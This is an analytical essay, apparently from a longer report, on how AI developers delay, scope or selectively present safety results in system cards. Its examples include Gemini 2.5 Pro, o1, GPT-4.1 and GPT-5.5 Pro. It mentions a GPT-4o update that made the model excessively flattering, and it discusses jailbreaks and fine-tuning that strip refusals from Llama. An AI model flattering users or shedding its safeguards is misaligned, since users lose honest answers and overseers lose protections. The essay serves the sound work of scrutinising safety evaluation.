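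Google then named testers for the first time, telling TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said the institute had received the model only after the 25 March release, but did not say how long after.

### Google's defence

Google called the suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". It said that it had tested the model before release, that the release was experimental, and that the card would come with the production launch. It planned to publish a full technical report once per model family, after general availability. Google also said that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute and other third parties, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

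The claim about testing before release is plausible but hard to confirm for the tests that matter most. The April card says that Google ran a range of evaluations "prior to release", including those for dangerous capabilities. The May card drops the words "prior to release" and explains that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given Google confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Under its alert thresholds, if one model stays below the alert, Google assumes that models built before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. On that reasoning, it could have released Gemini 2.5 first and tested it afterwards. The change of wording may be ordinary editing, but it leaves open whether Google had its cyber results by 25 March.

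The kind of failing depends on the answer. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, said of the April card that either Google had not finished testing its most powerful model, or it had finished and was holding the results until a wider launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote him calling the document "meager". If the tests were unfinished, Google had no results to disclose selectively, but it had released the model without them. If Google already had the cyber result, then for about a month it withheld a finding that would have changed a careful reader's view of how close the model was to a threshold. Readers could tell from the promise of a report "coming soon" that something was missing, but not that a test had produced a warning.

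The "experimental" label is the weakest part of the defence, because Google had released the model to the general public. Google's statement about the UK institute is true, and the institute may well have helped with later versions. But someone who read that such checks are part of Google's "development process" would naturally assume they came before the public release.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues that Google's late report violated only the spirit of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, but that its refusal to say whether governments were involved explicitly violated paragraph VIII. The second charge is persuasive for April to August, when Google had received direct questions and had not answered them. The charge about timing is weaker because the promise sets no deadline and includes the phrase "as appropriate", although Google had given the UK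 institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

### Other releases in 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It published the tool's safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI told TIME that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the launch.

On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would publish no system card because it was "not a frontier model". In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noted that system cards were voluntary but that OpenAI had made several commitments to governments about transparency. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that the model's improvements made a report more important, since a more sophisticated model can pose more risk.

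In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson defends the missing report by citing the 2023 commitment, which covers only models beyond the industry frontier, and a passage of OpenAI's framework that focuses on deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. If the "current" frontier means the frontier at the time of each release, GPT-4.1 was out of scope, because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had tested below the level at which OpenAI would consider a model unsafe to release. Without a report, outsiders could not check that GPT-4.1 was also below that level.

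CyberScoop also reports on outside testing by the firm SplxAI, which set up GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as financial-advice chatbots with the same safety instructions and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI got better results after spending four to five hours rewriting the instructions for GPT-4.1. The firm sells this kind of testing. Its results concern misbehaving chatbots rather than weapons or serious hacking, so they don't settle the question about thresholds. They do show that some safety information from OpenAI would have helped a business switching models.

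xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and the programmer Willison (2025) both noted. Futurism quotes Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who acknowledged that he worked for a competitor and complained that there was no information about any dangerous-capability tests. The "not a frontier model" argument would have been hard to make for a company's new flagship, and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments. TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. xAI's card for Grok 4 appears to carry the date 20 August, so TIME may have missed it, or xAI may have posted it later than that date.

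| Model (all 2025) | First public access | First safety report | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | February | 22 days later | Had tested rigorously before launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April; dangerous-capability results on 28 April | Release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None planned | Not a frontier model |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April | With the release | None needed |
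| Grok 4 | July | None at launch; card apparently dated 20 August | None reported |
| GPT-5 | August | Same day | None needed |

OpenAI published the timely reports but also gave the most explicit refusal to publish one, so knowing which company released a model explains little about whether its report was timely. OpenAI seems to have decided whether to publish based on how important it considered the model. A timely report can still lack detail. Kahn and Nolan found Meta's card for Llama 4, its flagship of April 2025, about as short and lacking in detail as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

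Critics had singled out four of the six releases in the table, so it cannot be used to estimate how often developers are late. Practice may also have changed since. OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 no card in 2025, but in September 2026 it added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card, with scores on the biological tests. Measuring delays across the industry would require every model's release date and the date of its first report, and the date of the first report can be hard to find. For example, Google DeepMind's list gives the date of each card's latest update, and seven of its cards for the open-weight Gemma family have the same date, 25 February 2025.

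### The argument that a late report does no harm

A company might reply that the delay harmed nobody, because Gemini 2.5 Pro turned out to be below every critical level and the people who decided to release it knew the test results. A more accurate report a month later may also serve readers better than a hurried one. For the same March version of the model, the April card reported a fall of 4.2 points in rule violations on image prompts, while the May card, which used improved tests, reported a fall of only 0.8 points.

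This argument depends on hindsight. On 25 March nobody outside Google could know that the results would be reassuring, and a practice of publishing late also applies to models with alarming results. If one release in twenty had a serious problem, late reports would do no harm for the other nineteen, but outsiders could not tell in advance which release had the problem.

Late reports from safe developers also make it easier for unsafe ones to hide bad results. When reports often take weeks, a launch without one looks less suspicious than it would if nearly everyone published on release day. Readers are less sure that the developer has any results yet, so by Dye's reasoning it can withhold more of the bad ones. It may withhold them only temporarily, but a launch brings a company most of its attention and many of its customers in the first few weeks.

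Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the description "safe" omits that the model set off a cyber alert, which Google considered serious enough to change its testing schedule. People who defend computer networks could have used the same warning, since it concerned what the next few versions might do. The delay also kept outsiders from influencing the release decision. Once hundreds of millions of people have access, an institute that finds a problem can ask the company to fix it, but it is too late to ask the company to postpone the release.

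A late safety report does more harm when the developer can no longer act on its findings. Google runs Gemini on its own computers, so it can add filters or withdraw the model if a late test goes badly. After an open-weight release, people already have copies of the model, so a report published three weeks later can only describe what they have.

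## Reports on a different version of the model from the one released

A system card published on release day can still describe a version of the model that the public never gets. A single name, such as o1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, covers a series of related systems, and an accurate result for one can mislead people about another. Readers therefore need to know which version was tested, and leaving that out can be selective disclosure even if every score is accurate.

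During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later ones are usually more capable. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model with strong hacking skills, had an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger April version. Anthropic released the April version to members of Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for cybersecurity testing. But some benchmark results came from the early checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and people who relied on those results concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. The UK AI Security Institute then tested the newer version on two simulated networks. It completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities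 advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Versions also differ in their safeguards, and testers often work without some of them. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model. OpenAI calls this common practice for dangerous-capability tests. Customers create more versions by fine-tuning, or training a model further on their own examples. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed OpenAI's revised safety framework overall but complained that it no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025).

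Companies also update models after release. In spring 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company reversed it, according to its account in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection of AI companies' answers about their safety practices published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Adler, who once led OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company did not know about the flattery because it had not run the right tests. GPT-4o's system card dated from 2024, so it could not cover the updated model.

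### The o1 card of December 2024

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in December 2024. In the system card, it rated the model's risk as Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, pointed out that by OpenAI's own benchmarks o1 was worse in many ways than o1-preview, the trial version it replaced.

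An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. In another thread he said the preparedness evaluations, the dangerous-capability tests behind the risk ratings, had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. He wrote that the real o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way", and that he was not sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better. When someone asked why the company did not test the current version and revise the document, he answered that progress was so rapid that it had to write more of these cards. He added that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, more than to show off their abilities.

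The commentator thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, collected these posts and objected that OpenAI had presented results from a substantially weaker model as o1's without telling readers. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which parts of the card covered the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later. His title claims more than Roon confirmed, because Roon's posts cover the preparedness tests and some benchmarks, and thezvi inferred that the refusal and jailbreak results also came from the older checkpoint. He also had to guess which version outside testers had, and assumed that METR had the full o1 because its results were so strong. He could not tell whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a setting that uses extra computation on each answer.

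Roon's defence misunderstands the purpose of the tests. Advertising a product with scores from a weaker checkpoint undersells it and harms nobody, but certifying that a model is not dangerous requires evidence about the most it could do, and a weaker checkpoint gives only a lower bound. Even so, the mistake probably did not lead OpenAI to release a model that its rules prohibited. thezvi thought that o1 might deserve a Medium rating in more areas but would have been surprised by a High one, and OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy Medium models. The mistake more likely harmed readers who took the flat scores in hacking and autonomy to mean that progress there had stalled.

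### How later cards identify the version tested

OpenAI (2025) was much clearer about which version it tested in its card for o3-mini, a smaller model in the same series, on 31 January. In a section on the scope of testing, it lists two checkpoints, a near-final one and the launched one. OpenAI ran the outside red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants on the near-final checkpoint, and everything else on the launched model. It explains that both have the same base model and that the launched one includes "small incremental post training improvements" (post-training is the late stage that shapes how a model responds to people). It judged that the earlier results remained valid, but it gives no measure of the difference between the checkpoints. It also warns that its comparison scores for models already on sale, such as GPT-4o, come from their latest versions and may not match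 the scores published at launch.

OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra goes further on safeguards by separating the ordinary model's scores from those of the helpful-only version. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) notes that the scores OpenAI advertised at launch may still differ slightly from what most users get in ChatGPT.

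In a comparison of eight flagship models of 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai ran their final safety tests on the version they released. It recorded no such statement for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. In the institute's survey that summer, OpenAI selected the option for having released the same version, but added that it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint and confirmed the automated results on the final one. This confirmation did not cover studies that depend on human experts, which are slow to repeat.

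### When an earlier checkpoint is a good stand-in

The developer's main argument for testing an earlier checkpoint is that testing takes time. For the o3-mini card, seven biologists spent a week answering questions with the model's help, and 46 experts supplied thousands of comparisons between human answers and those of o3-mini and several earlier models. If such work can't start until training is finished, the company has to delay the launch or hurry the testers. An outside team may well learn more from a month with a near-final model than from three days with the final one. OpenAI has given outsiders early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. It told the Future of Life Institute that for o3 it gave outsiders both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

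Relying on tests of a near-final checkpoint is reasonable when the result is far from the threshold and the later changes are small. Suppose the threshold for concern on a virology test is 60% and the near-final checkpoint scores 35%. The developer repeats the automated test on the launched model and gets 39%, and in past launches the last round of training never added more than 8 points. The developer then doesn't need to repeat the slower expert study done on the checkpoint. If the checkpoint had scored 55%, a gain of 8 points would have put the launched model over the threshold, and the developer would need to repeat the study. Google leaves a similar margin by setting its alert thresholds well below its critical levels. Testing an earlier checkpoint can even be the more cautious choice if it is more capable in the relevant area than the released model.

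However, it is hard to judge whether a change between versions is small. The checkpoint used for o1's ratings was worse at following instructions than the released model, which can lower scores on any long task with tools, including hacking. A modest improvement in that skill could raise many scores, even if the model has learned no new facts about computers. Results on conduct also carry over less well than results on knowledge, because post-training mostly changes how a model responds. By this reasoning, red-teaming is among the work most worth repeating on the final version, but OpenAI did not repeat it for o3-mini. OpenAI did run its automated jailbreak tests on the launched model, which partly makes up for this.

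The dispute returned in April 2025, when testers were alarmed that OpenAI was evaluating less advanced versions of its models than the ones it released, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The article is a second-hand account of Financial Times reporting. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness. Outsiders cannot check that claim unless they know how far the test results were from the threshold and the automated tests are repeated on the released version.

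### Results before and after safeguards

Comparing the right checkpoints is not enough if the card covers only one state of the safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results from both. A pre-mitigation test uses a version that refuses nothing and ideally shows everything the model can do. It estimates the harm if someone gets round the safeguards by a jailbreak, by fine-tuning or by stealing the model. A post-mitigation test estimates what the safeguards stop. Together they give four combinations, each calling for a different response:

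| Before safeguards | After safeguards | What a policymaker learns |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Refuses reliably | Risk is minimal; even releasing the weights is probably safe |
| No dangerous capability | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before a stronger model |
| Dangerous capability | Refuses reliably | May be safe to offer through a controlled service; the developer should not release the weights and must guard them against theft |
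| Dangerous capability | Often complies | The developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release |

A policymaker who sees only that a model reliably refuses cannot distinguish the first row from the third, and so cannot judge whether publishing the weights would be harmless or reckless. Evidence of a dangerous capability alone is also not enough to judge whether a controlled service would be acceptable.

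Bowen and colleagues reviewed the disclosures of six developers and found that only OpenAI, in its o1 card, reported results in detail both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported dangerous-capability tests only on a "low-refusal" version of Claude, a term it did not define. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta's one sentence about weapons tests of Llama 3.1 did not make clear which version it had tested, and some models that Meta described as "without guardrails" in its hacking tests still refused requests. Alibaba published a brief check of refusals, and DeepSeek published nothing on safety for its V3 model. The review covers documents up to early 2025, and it cannot show whether a missing result was withheld or never existed. It also rates the o1 card highest even though that card's preparedness tests used an outdated checkpoint.

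### How a low score can hide a capability

Suppose a test has 100 questions on handling dangerous pathogens, and experts get 60 right. The helpful-only version of a model answers every question and gets 80 right. The released version refuses 70 questions and gets 24 of the other 30 right, so it is also 80% accurate on the questions it answers. If the developer counts refusals as wrong and publishes only the released version's score, readers see 24% and conclude that the model knows much less than an expert.

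A weak model that answers everything and gets 24 right has the same score. If *a* is the accuracy on the questions a model answers and *r* is the share it refuses, then

score = *a* × (1 − *r*)

and a reader who knows only the score cannot work out *a*. The two models behave very differently once someone finds a jailbreak. If it cuts refusals from 70 to 10, the first model scores 72% and passes the experts, while the weak model still scores 24%. Publishing the refusal rate would let readers divide 24 by 30, although the answer would be wrong if the model mostly refuses the questions it finds hardest. If the model refuses everything, there is nothing to divide.

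That extreme case occurs in practice. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released o3-mini reliably refused. At four stages of the process, the pre-mitigation version either doubled GPT-4o's pass rate or passed more than 20% of the time. On the tacit-knowledge test it scored 68%, above the 80th percentile of individual PhD experts (63%), and the released version was the only model compared that did not beat that percentile. The pre-mitigation version does not always do better, though. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 18% and the released version 23%, a gap of about five questions out of 108. A developer should publish both figures and base its judgement on the higher.

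Outsiders rarely get access to a pre-mitigation model, so Bowen and colleagues approximated one. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are mild enough for released models to answer, then turned some into 39 openly dangerous requests to see which models complied. o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15% of the requests, so on refusals alone they look about equally safe. On knowledge, o1 scored 70–75%, Claude about 55% and Gemini about 45%. GPT-4o scored about as high as o1 on knowledge and complied with half the requests. If the acceptable limit on knowledge is 60%, o1 falls in the third row of the table and Claude and Gemini in the first, but if the limit is 80%, none of the models counts as dangerous. Bowen and colleagues chose these limits only for illustration. With only 39 requests, a single answer changes the compliance rate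 by 2.6 points.

Their experiment with Meta's open-weight Llama models is more direct. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a small set of examples, including 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful prompts fell from 85% to 6%, while its chemistry score stayed at 64%. When anyone can download a model's weights, the pre-mitigation results describe a version that a moderately skilled user can produce.

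One objection is that a developer needs to show only that a model lacks a dangerous capability or that it reliably refuses to use it, since either would be enough for safety. Bowen and colleagues answer that governments also need to plan for stronger models and for safeguards that fail. A convincing finding that the model lacks the capability is also better evidence of safety than a high refusal rate, which may not hold up if the model is jailbroken. For misuse, a missing pre-mitigation result is therefore usually the more serious omission.

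OpenAI argues that testing a helpful-only version is enough for models whose weights it does not release. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had not fine-tuned its model to excel at dangerous tasks before testing it. A helpful-only test covers an attacker who removes the model's refusals, but not one who trains it further to make it more capable, so the argument depends on how well the company protects the weights and any fine-tuning service it sells. Producing a helpful-only version also creates a model worth stealing, a risk that Bowen and colleagues accept while recommending that access to it be restricted.

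## Elicitation in launch benchmarks and in dangerous-capability tests

Even when a developer tests exactly the version it releases, with and without safeguards, its scores can vary widely depending on how hard its testers work to bring out the model's abilities. The developer's incentives depend on the test, since a high score on a mathematics benchmark attracts customers, while a high score on a test of whether the model can help with weapons leads to stricter safeguards and perhaps a delayed launch. Asymmetric elicitation means reporting the best achievable score when advertising a model and the score of a weaker configuration when reporting how dangerous it is.

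If the developer never ran its dangerous-capability tests with full elicitation, its testing was weak, but that isn't in itself selective disclosure. However, the launch scores show that it knew how to elicit more from the model, and readers will naturally assume that both sets of scores come from the same configuration. The developer has disclosed selectively if it doesn't correct that assumption or if it withholds stronger results.

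### Settings that change a score

The configurations can differ in the tools the model has, its reasoning effort (how long it thinks before answering), the number of attempts, the token budget (how much text it may read and write), the scaffold, and any extra fine-tuning.

Results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, show the size of some of these effects. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), reports that the model scored 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) summarises the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the model on expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time on single attempts and 90.5% of the time when one success in five attempts was enough. The institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and found that performance was still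 improving at that limit.

Fine-tuning can matter even more if it removes refusals. OpenAI reported in the o3 card that the launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini refused questions about planning biological threats that their helpful-only versions could partly answer. The same was true of o3-mini.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the foundation's word for a scaffold) and 99.9% with another.

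The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction to condense the earlier part of a long conversation. With the adapter and reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness. Reasoning effort made little difference with the adapter but a large difference on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort.

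OpenAI had found the same effect in July with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two employees say Sol's official score of 7.8% puzzled them, so they looked at how it had played. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the employees kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

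OpenAI's launch page for Astra listed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra on a harness with two changed settings, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the mismatch and acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra still leads by a wide margin, 62.7% to 7.8%. But OpenAI had argued in July that this harness understated Sol's ability, and in September it used Sol's score from it as the baseline.

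ARC Prize publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A test of hacking or weapons knowledge has to measure the model's full ability, because an attacker will use whatever software works best.

The July episode also suggests how a developer could unintentionally end up with asymmetric elicitation. OpenAI's staff found the fault in the harness because the low score disappointed them. A low score on a hacking test is good news for a launch, so people have less reason to look for a fault. In 2024, Google's Project Naptime applied fairly basic elicitation techniques to a set of Meta's hacking tests, and the success rate on one class of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

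### OpenAI's Pro models

OpenAI sells a stronger setting of its main models under the name Pro. It describes Pro as the same underlying model with "parallel test time compute". This probably means the system makes several attempts at a question in parallel and then selects or combines the results, though outsiders don't know the exact method. In OpenAI's API, GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5.

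OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 without its own system card. It said o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it had better uses for its time, it should have said so. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's results in the charts, since they were presumably different from o3's.

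OpenAI gave a fuller argument in its August 2025 card for GPT-5. It called the safety results for the ordinary reasoning version "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5 Pro, so it repeated only the biological tests on Pro. It made this exception because parallel computation can raise some scores and the ordinary version was already near the High threshold in biology. The same reasoning makes it acceptable to rely on an earlier checkpoint when its results are far from a threshold, and OpenAI applied it correctly here.

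GPT-5.2 Pro followed on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.4 Pro with its own benchmark scores, but the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, the ordinary reasoning version. The launch page for GPT-5.5 lists scores for both generations:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 27.1% | 38.0% | 35.4% | 39.6% |
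| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 82.7% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 90.1% |
| GeneBench (data analysis in genetics) | 19.0% | 25.6% | 25.0% | 33.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 52.1% | 58.7% | 52.2% | 57.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 73.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% | Not given |
| GDPval (office work) | 83.0% | 82.0% | 84.9% | 82.3% |

Pro improves most of these scores by between 4 and 11 points and slightly lowers the one for office work. The gains on GeneBench are the most relevant to biological risk, although analysing genetic data is very different from making a weapon. OpenAI left Pro's cells blank for all the coding and cybersecurity benchmarks on the launch page, so the page doesn't show whether Pro is better at hacking either.

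### How far the proxy argument holds

The ordinary model's results may be a good guide to Pro's or a poor one, depending on how the card counts attempts. Suppose the ordinary model solves a task on 30% of independent attempts. Suppose also that Pro makes eight attempts at once and, if at least one succeeds, picks a successful one 80% of the time. Pro's success rate is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.7⁸) ≈ 75%

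A card that reports the ordinary model's single attempts shows 30%, which is much too low for Pro. A card that counts the task as solved when any of 12 attempts succeeds shows 1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 99%, which is more than Pro achieves. More generally, a system that only selects among *n* attempts cannot score higher than the ordinary model does when allowed *n* attempts. OpenAI scores its capture-the-flag hacking challenges over 12 attempts, so these results are already an upper limit for a Pro setting that chooses among 12 or fewer. The limit does not hold if Pro can combine partial ideas from several attempts into a solution that no single attempt contains.

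The calculation is also more reassuring for hacking than for biology. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked and can discard eleven failed attempts out of twelve. A novice with twelve different answers to a question about a failed laboratory procedure may not know which one is right. If Pro is good at choosing the right answer, it gives the novice help that twelve answers from the ordinary model do not.

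One reader of the debate suggested a broader reason for OpenAI's policy. Anyone can roughly imitate Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. If the ordinary model is safe even when users put their own scaffolds around it, it should also be safe inside OpenAI's. This is a good argument if the testers tried scaffolds at least as effective as Pro, but people reading the card can check that only if it describes the scaffolds.

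### An accidental discovery and a correction

Two independent researchers noticed the missing results after running a benchmark on the wrong model. While preparing a safety evaluation of another company's model, they meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, on GPT-5.2 Thinking, but ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro at a cost of about $6,000. Pro did noticeably better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. When they looked for official results to compare with their own, they found no safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro.

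In March 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, they published a post arguing that the company had now done this at least twice. They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks, though they inferred this from its general benchmark scores rather than from tests of those tasks. They also guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the strongest model for some dual-use biology for about two months, until Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's classifiers also protect Pro. They complained that outsiders had lost a way to track how quickly dangerous abilities were improving.

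A reader soon pointed the researchers to OpenAI's statement on o3-pro, and they replied with the explanation from the GPT-5 card. They added a prominent correction acknowledging that the gap went back at least to o3-pro and that Pro was probably a scaffold around the ordinary model rather than a separate one. They withdrew their claim that nobody had commented on the problem, since others had already criticised it, but kept their recommendation that a small outside team should test such models soon after release.

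The correction weakens the charge that OpenAI had released an untested model, because it had tested the underlying model and published the results. It leaves a narrower charge that is harder to answer. OpenAI's reasoning in the GPT-5 card implies that it should test Pro separately when the ordinary model is close to a threshold, and GPT-5.2 may have been close in cybersecurity. OpenAI names GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking as the earlier models it treated as High in that area, which suggests that GPT-5.2 was below High but a model released soon afterwards was not. A result for GPT-5.2 Pro on the hacking tests would have been useful to readers, who cannot tell whether OpenAI had one.

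### What OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 Pro

In April 2026, OpenAI stated its policy on testing Pro in the introduction to the GPT-5.5 card. It generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tests Pro separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks" or the safeguards needed. The card includes some results from the separate tests.

On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.5 and two earlier models fell below the 80% mark when OpenAI excluded refusals. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, one question above the mark, which OpenAI reports in a sentence under the chart as "not pictured". A reader who looked only at the chart would conclude that no version had matched the experts. The result doesn't change the model's classification, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology. Leaving it off the chart is poor presentation rather than selective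 disclosure, because OpenAI states the score under it.

On a set of biochemistry problems, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Switching on Pro raised the score about five times as much as the new model generation did. OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate further only if scores jumped by 30%, and neither gain reached that threshold.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI did less. It skipped the capture-the-flag challenges for Pro and gave a fair reason, that GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. Pro did slightly better than earlier models on CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications. The table of results for simulated networks has no column for Pro, though GPT-5.5 had failed one of the fifteen scenarios and a result for Pro could still have been informative.

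OpenAI also offered a Pro setting for GPT-6 Astra in September but listed no separate scores for it on the launch page. The scores on that page are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the highest among completed runs at different effort levels, whereas OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's scores at a single stated effort level.

### The stated settings for GPT-5.5

Comparing the launch page for GPT-5.5 with the dangerous-capability section of its card shows which settings a reader can know:

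| Setting | Launch page | Dangerous-capability section of the card |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | "xhigh" for all OpenAI models | Not stated |
| Tools | Stated for Humanity's Last Exam and an image test | Stated for several tests, such as a Linux machine with hacking tools for capture-the-flag |
| Attempts | Single pass for one coding test; otherwise not stated | 12 for capture-the-flag; 16 for simulated networks; average of single attempts for CVE-Bench |
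| Token budget | Not stated | No figures for in-house tests; 50 million or 100 million per attempt for the UK institute's |
| Scaffold | Not stated, except that a customer-service test had no prompt tuning | Described in outline for the main hacking tests |
| Refusals and fine-tuning | Not stated | Both raw and refusal-adjusted scores for a biological test; versions with fewer refusals for the British and American government institutes |
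| Pro setting | Scores on eight benchmarks | Results discussed for three tests |

The table doesn't support a simple claim that OpenAI worked harder to elicit its model's capabilities in launch benchmarks than in dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI allowed more attempts in the system card's tests than in the launch page's, and was more open about how many it allowed. It gave the model 12 tries at each capture-the-flag challenge and counted a simulated network as breached if any one of 16 trials succeeded.

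The clearest gap is in reasoning effort. OpenAI said on the launch page that it used the "xhigh" setting for every advertised score, but the card doesn't give the setting for the tests of biology, hacking and AI research. OpenAI may well have used the same setting, but a lower one could make a large difference, as Astra's scores on the Standard ARC-AGI-3 harness show. Comparing the hacking scores doesn't reveal which setting was used, because the launch page's 88.1% is for an expanded set that includes harder challenges than those in the card.

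### Tests that elicit more than a launch score

Some dangerous-capability tests use much stronger elicitation than any advertised benchmark. Launch scores measure the product that customers can buy, whereas a good dangerous-capability test estimates what the model could do if someone removed its restrictions.

OpenAI made a helpful-only version of o3 through what it called custom post-training, and also used scaffolds and different prompts. Only helpful-only o3 with web browsing, a combination no customer had, matched or beat the median expert's score of 42% on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI ran 16 trials of each hacking exercise and scored the best set over 12 attempts. By this measure, o3 had a success rate of 59% on professional-level challenges.

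OpenAI went further with GPT-5.5 in its search for unknown flaws in browsers and other well-protected software. The scaffold let the model follow many lines of investigation in parallel, and OpenAI supervised and redirected the campaigns over several days. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws but didn't turn any of them into a complete working attack. A low result under these conditions is much better evidence that the model was below the Critical threshold than a low result on a short test.

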